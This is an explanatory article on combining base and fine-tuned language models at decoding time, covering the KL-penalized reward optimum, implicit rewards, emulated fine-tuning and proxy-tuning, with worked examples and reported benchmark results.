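# Combining base and fine-tuned language models at decoding time, and what it shows about their motivations

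## Writing a fine-tuned model as a base model plus a difference

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers build most AI assistants by training a language model in two phases. They first train it on a very large body of text, and then train it further on a smaller, more specific set of texts so that it answers questions and follows instructions. This second phase is called fine-tuning. The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the model after it.

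Decoding means producing text step by step from a model's probabilities. Several methods run a base model and a fine-tuned model side by side during decoding and compare the scores they give to every possible next word. Some methods add the difference in scores to the scores of a third, usually larger model, some scale the difference up or down, and some switch between the two models from one word to the next. None of these methods changes the models themselves. Because the methods separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, their results also bear on what fine-tuning does to a model's motivations, if a model has any.

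### Tokens, logits and the stages of training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the constant cancels in the division. The software samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

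Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters until it gives high probability to each next token in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and the fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B both name George W. Bush. Llama then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia, while Tülu gives Bush's dates in office and stops.

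Fine-tuning on demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, uses the same loss function as pretraining but different data. Developers give the model example conversations and train it to predict only the replies. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly ten thousand such examples, and the later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million.

Tuning on preferences or rewards works on whole answers instead. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which one people prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers that score well. A newer variant replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

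Most models go through several of these stages, so "base" is a relative term. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations as the base and look at what preference tuning adds. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the pretrained model, so the difference covers all later training.

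### Reward with a penalty for moving

Expected reward alone is a poor training objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model that maximized only expected reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models also have errors, and optimizing hard against them tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

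The usual remedy is a cost for moving away from the starting point. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives to answer y after prompt x, q(y | x) for the same probability under the model in training, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training looks for the q that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q is the average over answers that q produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(y | x) − log p(y | x) over those same answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the base model. The number β is the strength of the penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, too large a β leaves the model close to where it began, and too small a β lets it overfit the reward and lose coherence. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning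 from human feedback used a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over answers from q, so they combine into one:

E_q[ r(x, y) − β log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E_q[ log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

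The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). What remains is the average of the logarithm of q divided by p · exp(r/β). That last product would be a probability distribution except that it need not add up to one, so divide it by its own sum over all answers:

Z(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between q and the distribution p · exp(r/β) / Z(x), minus log Z(x). The second piece does not depend on q. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hence the optimum:

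q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal tuned model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the odds shift in favor of the higher-reward answer by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tuned model as the posterior. On this reading, fine-tuning and decoding-time methods are two ways to approximate the same target distribution, which is the theoretical justification for much of what follows. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters until the network comes close to the target, while decoding-time methods leave the network unchanged and alter how one samples from it.

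*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that because tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice even a very unlikely answer can become likely if its reward is high enough. An answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 14β over all the alternatives to become as likely as the rest combined.

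Actual training only approaches this optimum. The optimum is taken over all possible distributions, but a network can represent only some of them. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10^94 twenty-token answers.

### The log-ratio and the implicit reward

Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

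The first logarithm on the right is the log-ratio, or the log probability of an answer under the tuned model minus its log probability under the base model. Mitchell and colleagues call it the "behavior delta". Other papers use a logit offset, which differs from the log-ratio only by a constant that softmax removes. Log-ratios from successive training stages add up, so the log-ratio between a finished assistant and the pretrained model it started from is the sum of the log-ratios for the demonstration and preference stages.

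The implicit reward is the log-ratio treated as the reward for which the tuned model would be the optimal policy under the KL penalty. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is a language model.) It specifies less than an ordinary reward function does. The term β · log Z(x) is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal model. The log-ratio therefore ranks answers to the same prompt but doesn't show whether one prompt is better to face than another. It also determines only r/β, so nobody can tell from the two models alone whether the reward was strong and the penalty heavy, or both were proportionally smaller.

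Developers also compute this difference in log probabilities during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives β times the difference as the usual estimate of the KL penalty at each token. The same quantity is therefore a penalty during training and a reward afterwards. These two roles are consistent because, at the optimum, reward minus penalty equals β · log Z(x) for every answer. If it were higher for some answer, shifting probability toward that answer would raise the total.

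Rafailov and colleagues turned the rearranged formula into a training method. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If β times the log-ratio replaces each reward, the unknown constant cancels. A developer can then train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The log-ratio is therefore part of the training loss, not just a quantity reconstructed after training.

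Many tuned models are not trained with the penalized objective. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses no explicit reward. *Olmo 3*, a family of open models, was trained from a single pretrained model using demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. One can still divide the tuned probabilities by the base probabilities in such cases, and Mitchell and colleagues note that any fine-tuned model can be rewritten this way. However, the derivation then no longer connects the log-ratio to a reward used in training.

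### A three-token example

Suppose the text so far is a question about the capital of France, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Token A starts another question, token B starts an answer, and token C is a line break. A pretrained model may well continue with another question, as if the text were a quiz sheet. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Base probability | Tuned probability | Ratio | Log-ratio | Base × ratio |
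|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | +0.69 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives back the tuned model's probabilities. The last column adds up to 1, so Z is 1 and no rescaling is needed. The same calculation works with logits. The logarithms of the base probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, can serve as the base model's logits. Adding the log-ratios gives −1.20, −0.51 and −2.30, and softmax turns these into 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

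The log-ratios can be read as rewards, with β equal to 1 and an answer that ends after one token. The tuned model has an average reward of 0.21 and a KL penalty of 0.21, for a total of zero. The base model has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.21. A model that always produced B would get the full reward of 0.69 and a penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.51, which is lower than the base model's. No other distribution over the three tokens has a total as high as the tuned model's.

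Adding 5 to all three rewards would raise each of these totals by 5 and leave their order unchanged. Setting β to 0.1 and dividing the rewards by ten would give the same tuned model. The zero for token C means that its reward equals β · log Z, the level at which tuning leaves a probability unchanged. It doesn't mean that C is neutral in any absolute sense.

Under the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 1, the gap between A and B corresponds to a person who prefers B in 80 percent of comparisons, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. With β at 0.1, the same two language models, with the same log-ratio, correspond to a person who prefers B in under 54 percent.

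### From whole answers to single tokens

Answers usually have many tokens, and decoding methods work on one at a time. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the difference between the models can be calculated token by token. Interpreting a single token's log-ratio as a reward needs more care, because reward models score finished answers, not individual tokens.

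Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the log-ratio of a single token amounts to. Let V be the best total that a model can expect to earn from a given point in the text onward, penalties included. For an optimal model,

β × (log-ratio of a token) = (reward for that token) + (V after the token) − (V before it)

If the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, every token before the last has a reward of zero. Its log-ratio can still be large, because the token can affect how well the rest of the answer is likely to score. A tuned model might strongly favor opening with the word "First" because orderly answers tend to score well later. Over a complete answer, the V terms cancel in pairs and the sum is the total reward minus V at the start, which is again β · log Z(x). The formula for whole answers therefore still holds, but a high log-ratio at one token is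 poor evidence that training rewarded that token itself.

Working token by token is more practical because rescaling requires a sum over only the vocabulary, whereas Z(x) requires a sum over every possible answer. For a tuned model and its own base, as in the table, multiplying the base model's probabilities by the ratio at each token recovers the tuned model exactly. If a method uses a different base model, or multiplies the log-ratio by a number other than 1 (the mixing weight), rescaling at each token generally gives a different distribution from rescaling once over whole answers. Such methods approximate the formula, and how well they do so has to be tested by experiment.

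### Earlier uses, and three questions

The arithmetic is older than its use on base and tuned versions of chat models. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a pretrained model away from toxic text by adding to its logits a multiple of the difference between the logits of a model tuned on inoffensive comments and those of a model tuned on toxic comments. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted a small model's log probabilities from a large model's to get more coherent prose. It had to exclude tokens to which the large model gave a low probability, because in one of the paper's examples the largest difference belonged to a nonsensical token with a probability of three in a billion.

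Writing a fine-tuned model as a base model plus a difference suggests, but does not establish, that pretraining supplies knowledge and habits and fine-tuning adds a set of preferences over them. It leaves open whether the difference is a reward, in the sense that it can be moved to another model with the same effect. It also leaves open whether the base model survives intact inside the tuned model or only as a separate file, and whether the two parts are competing drives. A drive here is a motivational state that can by itself push behavior in a direction and can oppose another such state in the same agent.

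## Emulated fine-tuning across model sizes

If a tuned model is a base plus a difference, one can take the base from a model of one size and the difference from a model of another. Mitchell and colleagues tried this in 2023 and called it emulated fine-tuning, because it imitates the result of a fine-tuning run that nobody has carried out. They wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. Their practical motive was that many groups could afford to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, but few could afford to fine-tune one with 180 billion.

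### The formula and the sampling loop

Write p_S and q_S for the probabilities that a small base model and its tuned version give to the next token, and p_L and q_L for those of a large pair. Up-scaling gives each possible next token t the score

log p_L(t) + [ log q_S(t) − log p_S(t) ]

which amounts to multiplying the large base model's probability by the ratio q_S / p_S and rescaling. With Meta's Llama-2 family, for instance, the sum is the 70-billion-parameter (70B) base plus the difference between the 7B chat model and the 7B base. Down-scaling swaps the sizes:

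log p_S(t) + [ log q_L(t) − log p_L(t) ]

Down-scaling combines fine-tuning at large scale with pretraining at small scale. It is useful only for experiments, since anyone who can run it already has the large fine-tuned model and could sample from that with less compute.

In one example from the paper, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth, the right city and a wrong city. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it favors the wrong city. Dividing its probabilities by the small base model's therefore gives a ratio that raises both cities and lowers the year. The large base model favors the right city over the wrong one but may also continue with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the year less likely and leaves the right city as the most likely answer.

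To produce one token, the software runs the text so far through the large base model, the small base model and the small tuned model. It combines their log probabilities, samples a token and adds it to the text all three models read. The models must share a vocabulary, or the sum has no meaning. Because the software rescales the probabilities at each token, the result only approximates the reward formula.

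In the three-token example from the Paris question, suppose the small pair stays the same and a larger base model gives a probability of 0.2 to another question (A), 0.2 to an answer (B) and 0.6 to a line break (C).

| Token | Large base | Ratio from small pair | Product | Up-scaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

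The products add up to 1.1, so they need rescaling to sum to 1. Fine-tuning has made B four times as likely as A, when the two were equally likely under the large base model. But C, the line break, is still the most likely token, although the small tuned model gave it only 0.1. The large base model gave C three times the probability of B, and the small pair's ratios raise B relative to C by a factor of only two. A confident base model can thus outweigh the difference between the small models. This is desirable when its confidence reflects a fact that the small models lack, but it can also preserve a habit that fine-tuning should have removed.

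The same sum has a second reading. Moving the brackets gives

log q_S(t) + [ log p_L(t) − log p_S(t) ]

which is the small tuned model corrected by the difference between a large and a small base. In the example, the small tuned model's 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 times the ratios 1/3, 2/3 and 6 give the same three products. The arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether up-scaling adds manners to a knowledgeable model or knowledge to a well-mannered one.

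### Factuality and helpfulness

The main experiment used three families of open models from 2023, all since superseded. The Llama-2 pairs had 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the Falcon pairs 7 and 180 billion. For the first Llama generation, the bases had 7 and 65 billion parameters and the tuned models were Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 33B. No larger Vicuna existed, so the large tuned model was only half the size of the large base. Vicuna and the Falcon chat models were fine-tuned on shared conversations between people and chatbots, while Llama-2-chat also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

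Mitchell and colleagues drew 256 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which contains everyday requests such as film recommendations, and another 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of scientific or political matters. The small tuned model, the large tuned model, the up-scaled combination and the down-scaled combination each answered every prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 then counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a very critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

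The results are on a scale where 0 is the small tuned model's score and 1 is the large tuned model's. On average, up-scaling captured 0.67 of the improvement in factuality but only 0.30 in helpfulness. Down-scaling captured 0.73 of the improvement in helpfulness and 0.31 in factuality.

| Models and prompts | Up-scaling, factuality | Up-scaling, helpfulness | Down-scaling, factuality | Down-scaling, helpfulness |
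|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, Anthropic | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Llama-1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2, Anthropic | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, Anthropic | 0.58 | 0.25 | −2.39 | 0.67 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −1.53 | 0.64 |
| Reported average | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Down-scaling beat up-scaling on helpfulness in all six comparisons. The factuality results were less consistent. With the first Llama generation on ELI5, larger-scale fine-tuning improved factuality more than larger-scale pretraining did. The down-scaled Falcon models made more errors than the small Falcon chat model alone, and the reported average of 0.31 matches the individual values only if both Falcon results count as zero. Including their actual values would bring the average to about −0.35. Because of memory limits, Mitchell and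 colleagues ran the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision for down-scaling, which may have hurt the output. Scores also become extreme whenever the two tuned models differ little, since that difference is the denominator. The Falcon results make the average for down-scaled factuality nearly useless, but they don't contradict the general pattern.

### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on GPT-4's grading. To check how well it finds factual errors, Mitchell and colleagues had a 40B Falcon chat model answer 100 ELI5 questions and asked paid crowdworkers to count the errors. They compared only whether GPT-4 and the crowdworkers had found any errors in each answer, and the two agreed on 61 percent of the answers. Since GPT-4 found errors in roughly half of them, random guessing would have matched it about 50 percent of the time.

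Either GPT-4 or the crowdworkers could have caused such weak agreement, so the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements themselves. They sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers were also right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about 91 percent of the time and the crowdworkers about 70 percent. These figures are upper limits because both could make the same mistake. The check supports using GPT-4 over hurried human labelers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a reliable fact-checker, and the paper has no similar check for helpfulness.

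A systematic bias could favor up-scaling on one measure and down-scaling on the other, whereas random errors by the judge would only make the differences between models harder to detect. The factuality score counts errors per answer, so a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to make an error.

Programming problems don't need the judge, because unit tests can check whether the code works. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Llama-2-7B-chat solved 12.8 percent and Llama-2-70B-chat solved 28.0 percent. The up-scaled combination solved 22.0 percent, closing 60 percent of the gap. However, the 70B base model alone solved 20.7 percent, so the small pair's log-ratio added only about two problems.

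Up-scaling did better when the researchers multiplied the difference between the two base models, log p_L − log p_S, by 1.5. The combination then solved 25.6 percent, which is 84 percent of the way to the large chat model. On ELI5 the same change further reduced factual errors but made the answers somewhat less helpful, though still more helpful than the small chat model's. This fits the second reading of the formula, in which the difference between the base models carries the knowledge, and weighting it more heavily reduces the relative influence of the fine-tuning.

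### Blending helpfulness and harmlessness

Because the log-ratio is a separate term, one can also combine several of them. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B twice by direct preference optimization, once on comparisons about helpfulness and once on comparisons about harmlessness. Calling the tuned models q_help and q_safe, and the weight on helpfulness w, the combined score for a token is

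log p(t) + w · [ log q_help(t) − log p_S(t) ] + (1 − w) · [ log q_safe(t) − log p_S(t) ]

where p is either the 7B base itself or the 70B base. A weight of 1 gives pure helpfulness and a weight of 0 pure harmlessness. With the 7B base, p and p_S are the same model and cancel. What remains is w · log q_help + (1 − w) · log q_safe, a weighted geometric average of the two tuned models in which the base no longer appears. With the 70B base, the difference between the large and small bases is added on top.

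Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some requests. The paper's example is a user who asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model is equally likely to begin with instructions or a refusal, the helpful model prefers instructions by four to one, and the harmless model prefers refusal by four to one. A weight of one half on the helpful model makes the odds even, and a weight of three quarters makes them two to one in favor of instructions. At this first token, the blend changes how often each kind of answer begins, but it doesn't by itself produce an answer that satisfies both goals.

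Varying w produced a smooth curve of helpfulness against the share of harmful answers, both as judged by GPT-4. Using the 70B base model gave more helpfulness at every rate of harm, with no further training. Because the curve averages over many prompts, it could be smooth even if each answer were plainly helpful or plainly a refusal.

A later paper, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), combines tuned models in a similar way and proves that whether this works depends on the training penalty. If the penalty lacks what the paper calls a barrier, any method of combining the tuned models falls arbitrarily far short on some set of rewards. The KL penalty has this barrier because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so training never completely rules out an answer that the base model allowed. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), a framework for combining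 objectives at decoding time, argues that such blending should weigh steps of reasoning instead of tokens.

### Few tokens change much

Up-scaling barely changes most of the small tuned model's next-token predictions. Mitchell and colleagues compared the distributions with and without up-scaling at each token of a sample answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower. The distributions differed little at almost every token but substantially at a few, including a digit in the calorie count.

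This makes a known shortcut, speculative decoding, work well. The small tuned model first generates a block of several tokens alone. The two base models then process the whole block in one pass each, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and the software computes the up-scaled probabilities for every position. It keeps the tokens before the first one that the up-scaled model would not have sampled with the same random numbers, and resumes from there. The output is identical to that of ordinary up-scaling.

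With Llama-2, plain up-scaling produced about 6 tokens a second. Drafting tokens in blocks of eight raised this to 13.8 on the Anthropic prompts and 15.1 on ELI5, which is 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast. Blocks of sixteen were slower than blocks of eight because the software must discard more tokens from longer drafts. Without block drafting, the 70B model alone ran at 9.3 tokens a second and the 7B model at 28.

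Without it, the extra passes slow generation noticeably. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) measured emulated fine-tuning at 65 to 70 percent of the large base model's speed on two Llama combinations. Their alternative trains one network to output the difference directly, so it needs one small model instead of two. It reached similar accuracy and ran at 75 to 93 percent of the base model's speed. But in the Falcon 3 family, adding a 1B network's output to the untuned 7B and 10B models lowered their coding scores. Chijiwa and colleagues think this happened because tuning had barely improved the 1B model's coding, so its output acted as noise.

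When a small base model gives a token almost no probability, the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small one's can become enormous. Contrastive decoding needed a rule against such tokens. Mitchell and colleagues tested a similar safeguard for up-scaling, which ignored the ratio for any token outside the small tuned model's most likely choices, but it made little difference. The best setting reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, and stricter settings increased them. Contrastive decoding ranks tokens only by the difference between two models' log probabilities, whereas up-scaling also multiplies by the small tuned model's probability, which is usually tiny for nonsense.

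Adjusting single tokens suits some tasks better than others. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to guide larger models. Emulated fine-tuning was the best method for making film reviews positive, provided the log-ratio was multiplied by four, but it was clearly weaker on summarization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suggest that changing "hate" to "love" is enough to make a review positive, while a good summary requires coordinated changes over longer stretches. In their own method, the large model writes several candidate passages, and those with the highest log-ratio under the small pair are kept.

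They also tried emulated fine-tuning on large models that were already instruction-tuned, using weaker 7B pairs to guide them. The results mostly fell between those of the weak model and the strong model. The difference between a small tuned model and its base is evidently more useful to a large model that hasn't been tuned. Other researchers tested the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning, on a wider range of benchmarks.

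### Which training stage supplies what

Mitchell and colleagues inferred from these results that pretraining at larger scale gives a model more factual knowledge, while fine-tuning at larger scale makes it better at doing what the user wants. This inference is about the scale of each stage, since every combination they tested included both stages and each stage contributed something to both scores.

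Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which covered about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best scores that tuned models reach for a given amount of pretraining, then compared untuned models with those scores. The untuned models came close on tests of knowledge but fell far short on following instructions, as expected from the division between knowledge and behavior. But they also fell far short on hard mathematics, where the best scores for the same amount of pretraining kept rising over the years. Mathematical skill is neither factual knowledge nor conversational style, and later training evidently improves it a great deal.

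Helpfulness and factuality also develop at different speeds within a single course of training. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of models adapted for clinical use, the helpfulness and clarity of the Qwen2.5 models rose early and leveled off, while their factuality kept rising. The smallest model hardly improved in any of these, and the newer Qwen3 models changed much less.

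Fine-tuning can nevertheless change factuality a good deal even when the base model stays the same. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one 4B base model on about 3,500 example conversations, and fine-tuned it separately on a version of those conversations without the claims that the base model could not recall consistently when questioned. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original conversations got 36 percent of its claims right, and the model trained on the edited ones got 56 percent right. The second model declined to answer 252 times, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many correct claims in total. It had learned no additional facts, but a change of this kind would look like a gain in knowledge if measured by GPT-4's count of errors per answer.

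This complicates up-scaling in particular, because the questions a small model learns to decline depend on which ones it can't answer correctly. If its log-ratio includes a tendency to refuse questions about obscure people, adding it to a large base could produce refusals about people whom the large model could describe correctly. If the small model has learned to guess instead, the combination could produce answers about people whom the large model can't describe correctly.

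The formula can also change what a large model appears to know, not just how it behaves. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies it to two small models trained on different data, to make a large model predict as if it had learned from other texts. This is possible because a log-ratio contains whatever distinguishes its two models. For the chat models of 2023, that was mostly a way of answering, because their developers had added training on conversations.

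## Proxy-tuning a large model with a small pair

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) arrived at the up-scaling formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, at about the same time as Mitchell and colleagues but by a different route. They wanted proxy-tuning to replace fine-tuning for large models, including those whose developers keep the weights private, while using less compute. They compared it with direct tuning on standard benchmarks.

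### Experts and anti-experts

Alisa Liu had also led the work on DExperts, the 2021 method for steering a model away from toxic text, and the terms come from there. An "expert" is a model whose logits count positively, and an "anti-expert" one whose logits count negatively. In proxy-tuning the expert is any small tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning. With s for a model's logits, up-scaling with a mixing weight of 1 then becomes

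s_large(t) + [ s_expert(t) − s_anti(t) ]

The argument for proxy-tuning is that the two small models show which way tuning moves a prediction, and that a larger model should move the same way. In the paper's illustration, the models are asked who really caused the September 11 attacks. The small base model gives more probability to a conspiracy theory and the small chat model gives more to the truth, so their difference shifts the 13B base model, which favors neither, toward the truthful answer. The argument doesn't involve a reward or a KL penalty. It applies to experts from any kind of training, but it gives no reason to think the combination is optimal for anything.

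Liu and colleagues also give the second reading of the sum, s_expert + [ s_large − s_anti ], and point out that the bracketed term is the contrast used in contrastive decoding. On this reading, the formula should beat the small expert only where the large base model adds something useful to the expert's predictions.

### The Llama-2 results

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was the expert, the 7B base model was the anti-expert, and the pair steered the 13B and 70B base models. The models received no worked examples, always chose the most likely next token, and were tested on four benchmarks. AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests, and GPT-4 judged each answer against one from an older OpenAI model. GSM has arithmetic word problems. ToxiGen prompts a model with a list of hateful statements, and a classifier measures how often the continuation is toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions,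 many of them misleading, which the models answered both as multiple choice and in their own words. The score for answers in their own words is the share that are both true and informative.

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 91.1 percent of the performance gap between the base and chat models at 13B, and 88.1 percent at 70B. Their published scores give slightly different figures of 91.8 and 87.3 percent.

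| Task | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed by proxy-tuning | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
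| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |
| Mean | | | | | 87% | 76% |

Proxy-tuning closed only a little over half the gap in arithmetic, but the 121 percent on open-ended TruthfulQA offsets a good part of that shortfall in the mean. Counting the TruthfulQA result as 100 percent would lower the mean to 83 percent.

A more serious problem is that the gap is measured from base models, which often don't respond to questions properly without examples to imitate. Asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 13B base model repeats a line from a question-and-answer website until it runs out of room. Asked how much a woman earns from her ducks' eggs, it answers "$16" and shows no working. Any intervention that makes a model answer properly will close most of the gap. By the same formula, the 7B chat model closes 76 percent of the 70B gap and 87 percent of the 13B gap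 without help from a larger model. The large base model therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the average at 70B and about 5 at 13B.

Mitchell and colleagues measured improvement from the small tuned model's score, which is a harder test. Measured this way, the proxy-tuned 70B model closes 70 percent of the gap between the small chat model and the 70B chat model on AlpacaFarm, 31 percent on GSM and 27 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. This measure doesn't work for ToxiGen, where both chat models score zero, or for open-ended TruthfulQA, where the small chat model beats the large one.

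On the open-ended questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3 percent of the time and the 70B chat model 85.8 percent, with nearly equal informativeness. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering at decoding time may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. The other results in the table do not support this explanation. The 7B chat model presumably knows the least of the three tuned models, yet it also beats the 70B chat model on the open-ended questions. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the 70B chat model leads the proxy-tuned one by nine points. The small expert may simply have a more skeptical way of answering, which the large model picks up.

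The prompts also affect what these numbers measure. The chat expert received each question in its own chat format, while the large base model and the anti-expert received it without that format. For TruthfulQA, the expert's prompt also included instructions to be honest and not to pass on false information. Liu and colleagues report that these instructions dramatically improved the chat models' scores. The difference in logits on TruthfulQA therefore reflects the instructions as well as the tuning.

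### How much depends on the expert

A 7B pair could raise the 70B base model's GSM score above 32.0 percent when the expert was tuned for the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 7,500 GSM training problems. This expert solved 40.6 percent of the test problems, and the 70B base model steered by it solved 53.9 percent, slightly more than the 70B chat model. Directly tuning the 70B model on the same problems gave 67.9 percent, so proxy-tuning closed 76 percent of the gap between the base and directly tuned 70B models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, an expert tuned for the task scored 55.8 percent, the proxy-tuned 70B model 62.7 and the directly tuned one 63.1, so proxy-tuning closed 98 percent of the gap.

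The 98 percent figure depends on how good the direct tuning was. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also tune the 70B model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. This raised the TriviaQA score to 75.3 percent, and proxy-tuning closed 58 percent of the gap to that score. Proxy-tuning took much less time to train, since LoRA on the 70B model took about 15 times as long as full tuning of the 7B expert on the same hardware. But it generates text more slowly. With the three models running one after another, proxy-tuning took about 1.5 times as long as a tuned 70B model and about 2.4 times as long as a tuned 13B model.

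The GSM expert also passed on the format of its training solutions, which put intermediate equations in double angle brackets and the final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7 percent of the proxy-tuned models' solutions used the hash signs, though only the expert had been trained on them. The log-ratio can evidently raise the probability of tokens that are very unlikely under the large base model. Solutions in the correct format could still be wrong. On the egg problem, the 13B model with the GSM expert reproduced the layout but unnecessarily multiplied four eggs by seven, wrote that 13 − 28 = 15 and arrived at $30. The correct answer is $18, which the same base model reached with the chat expert.

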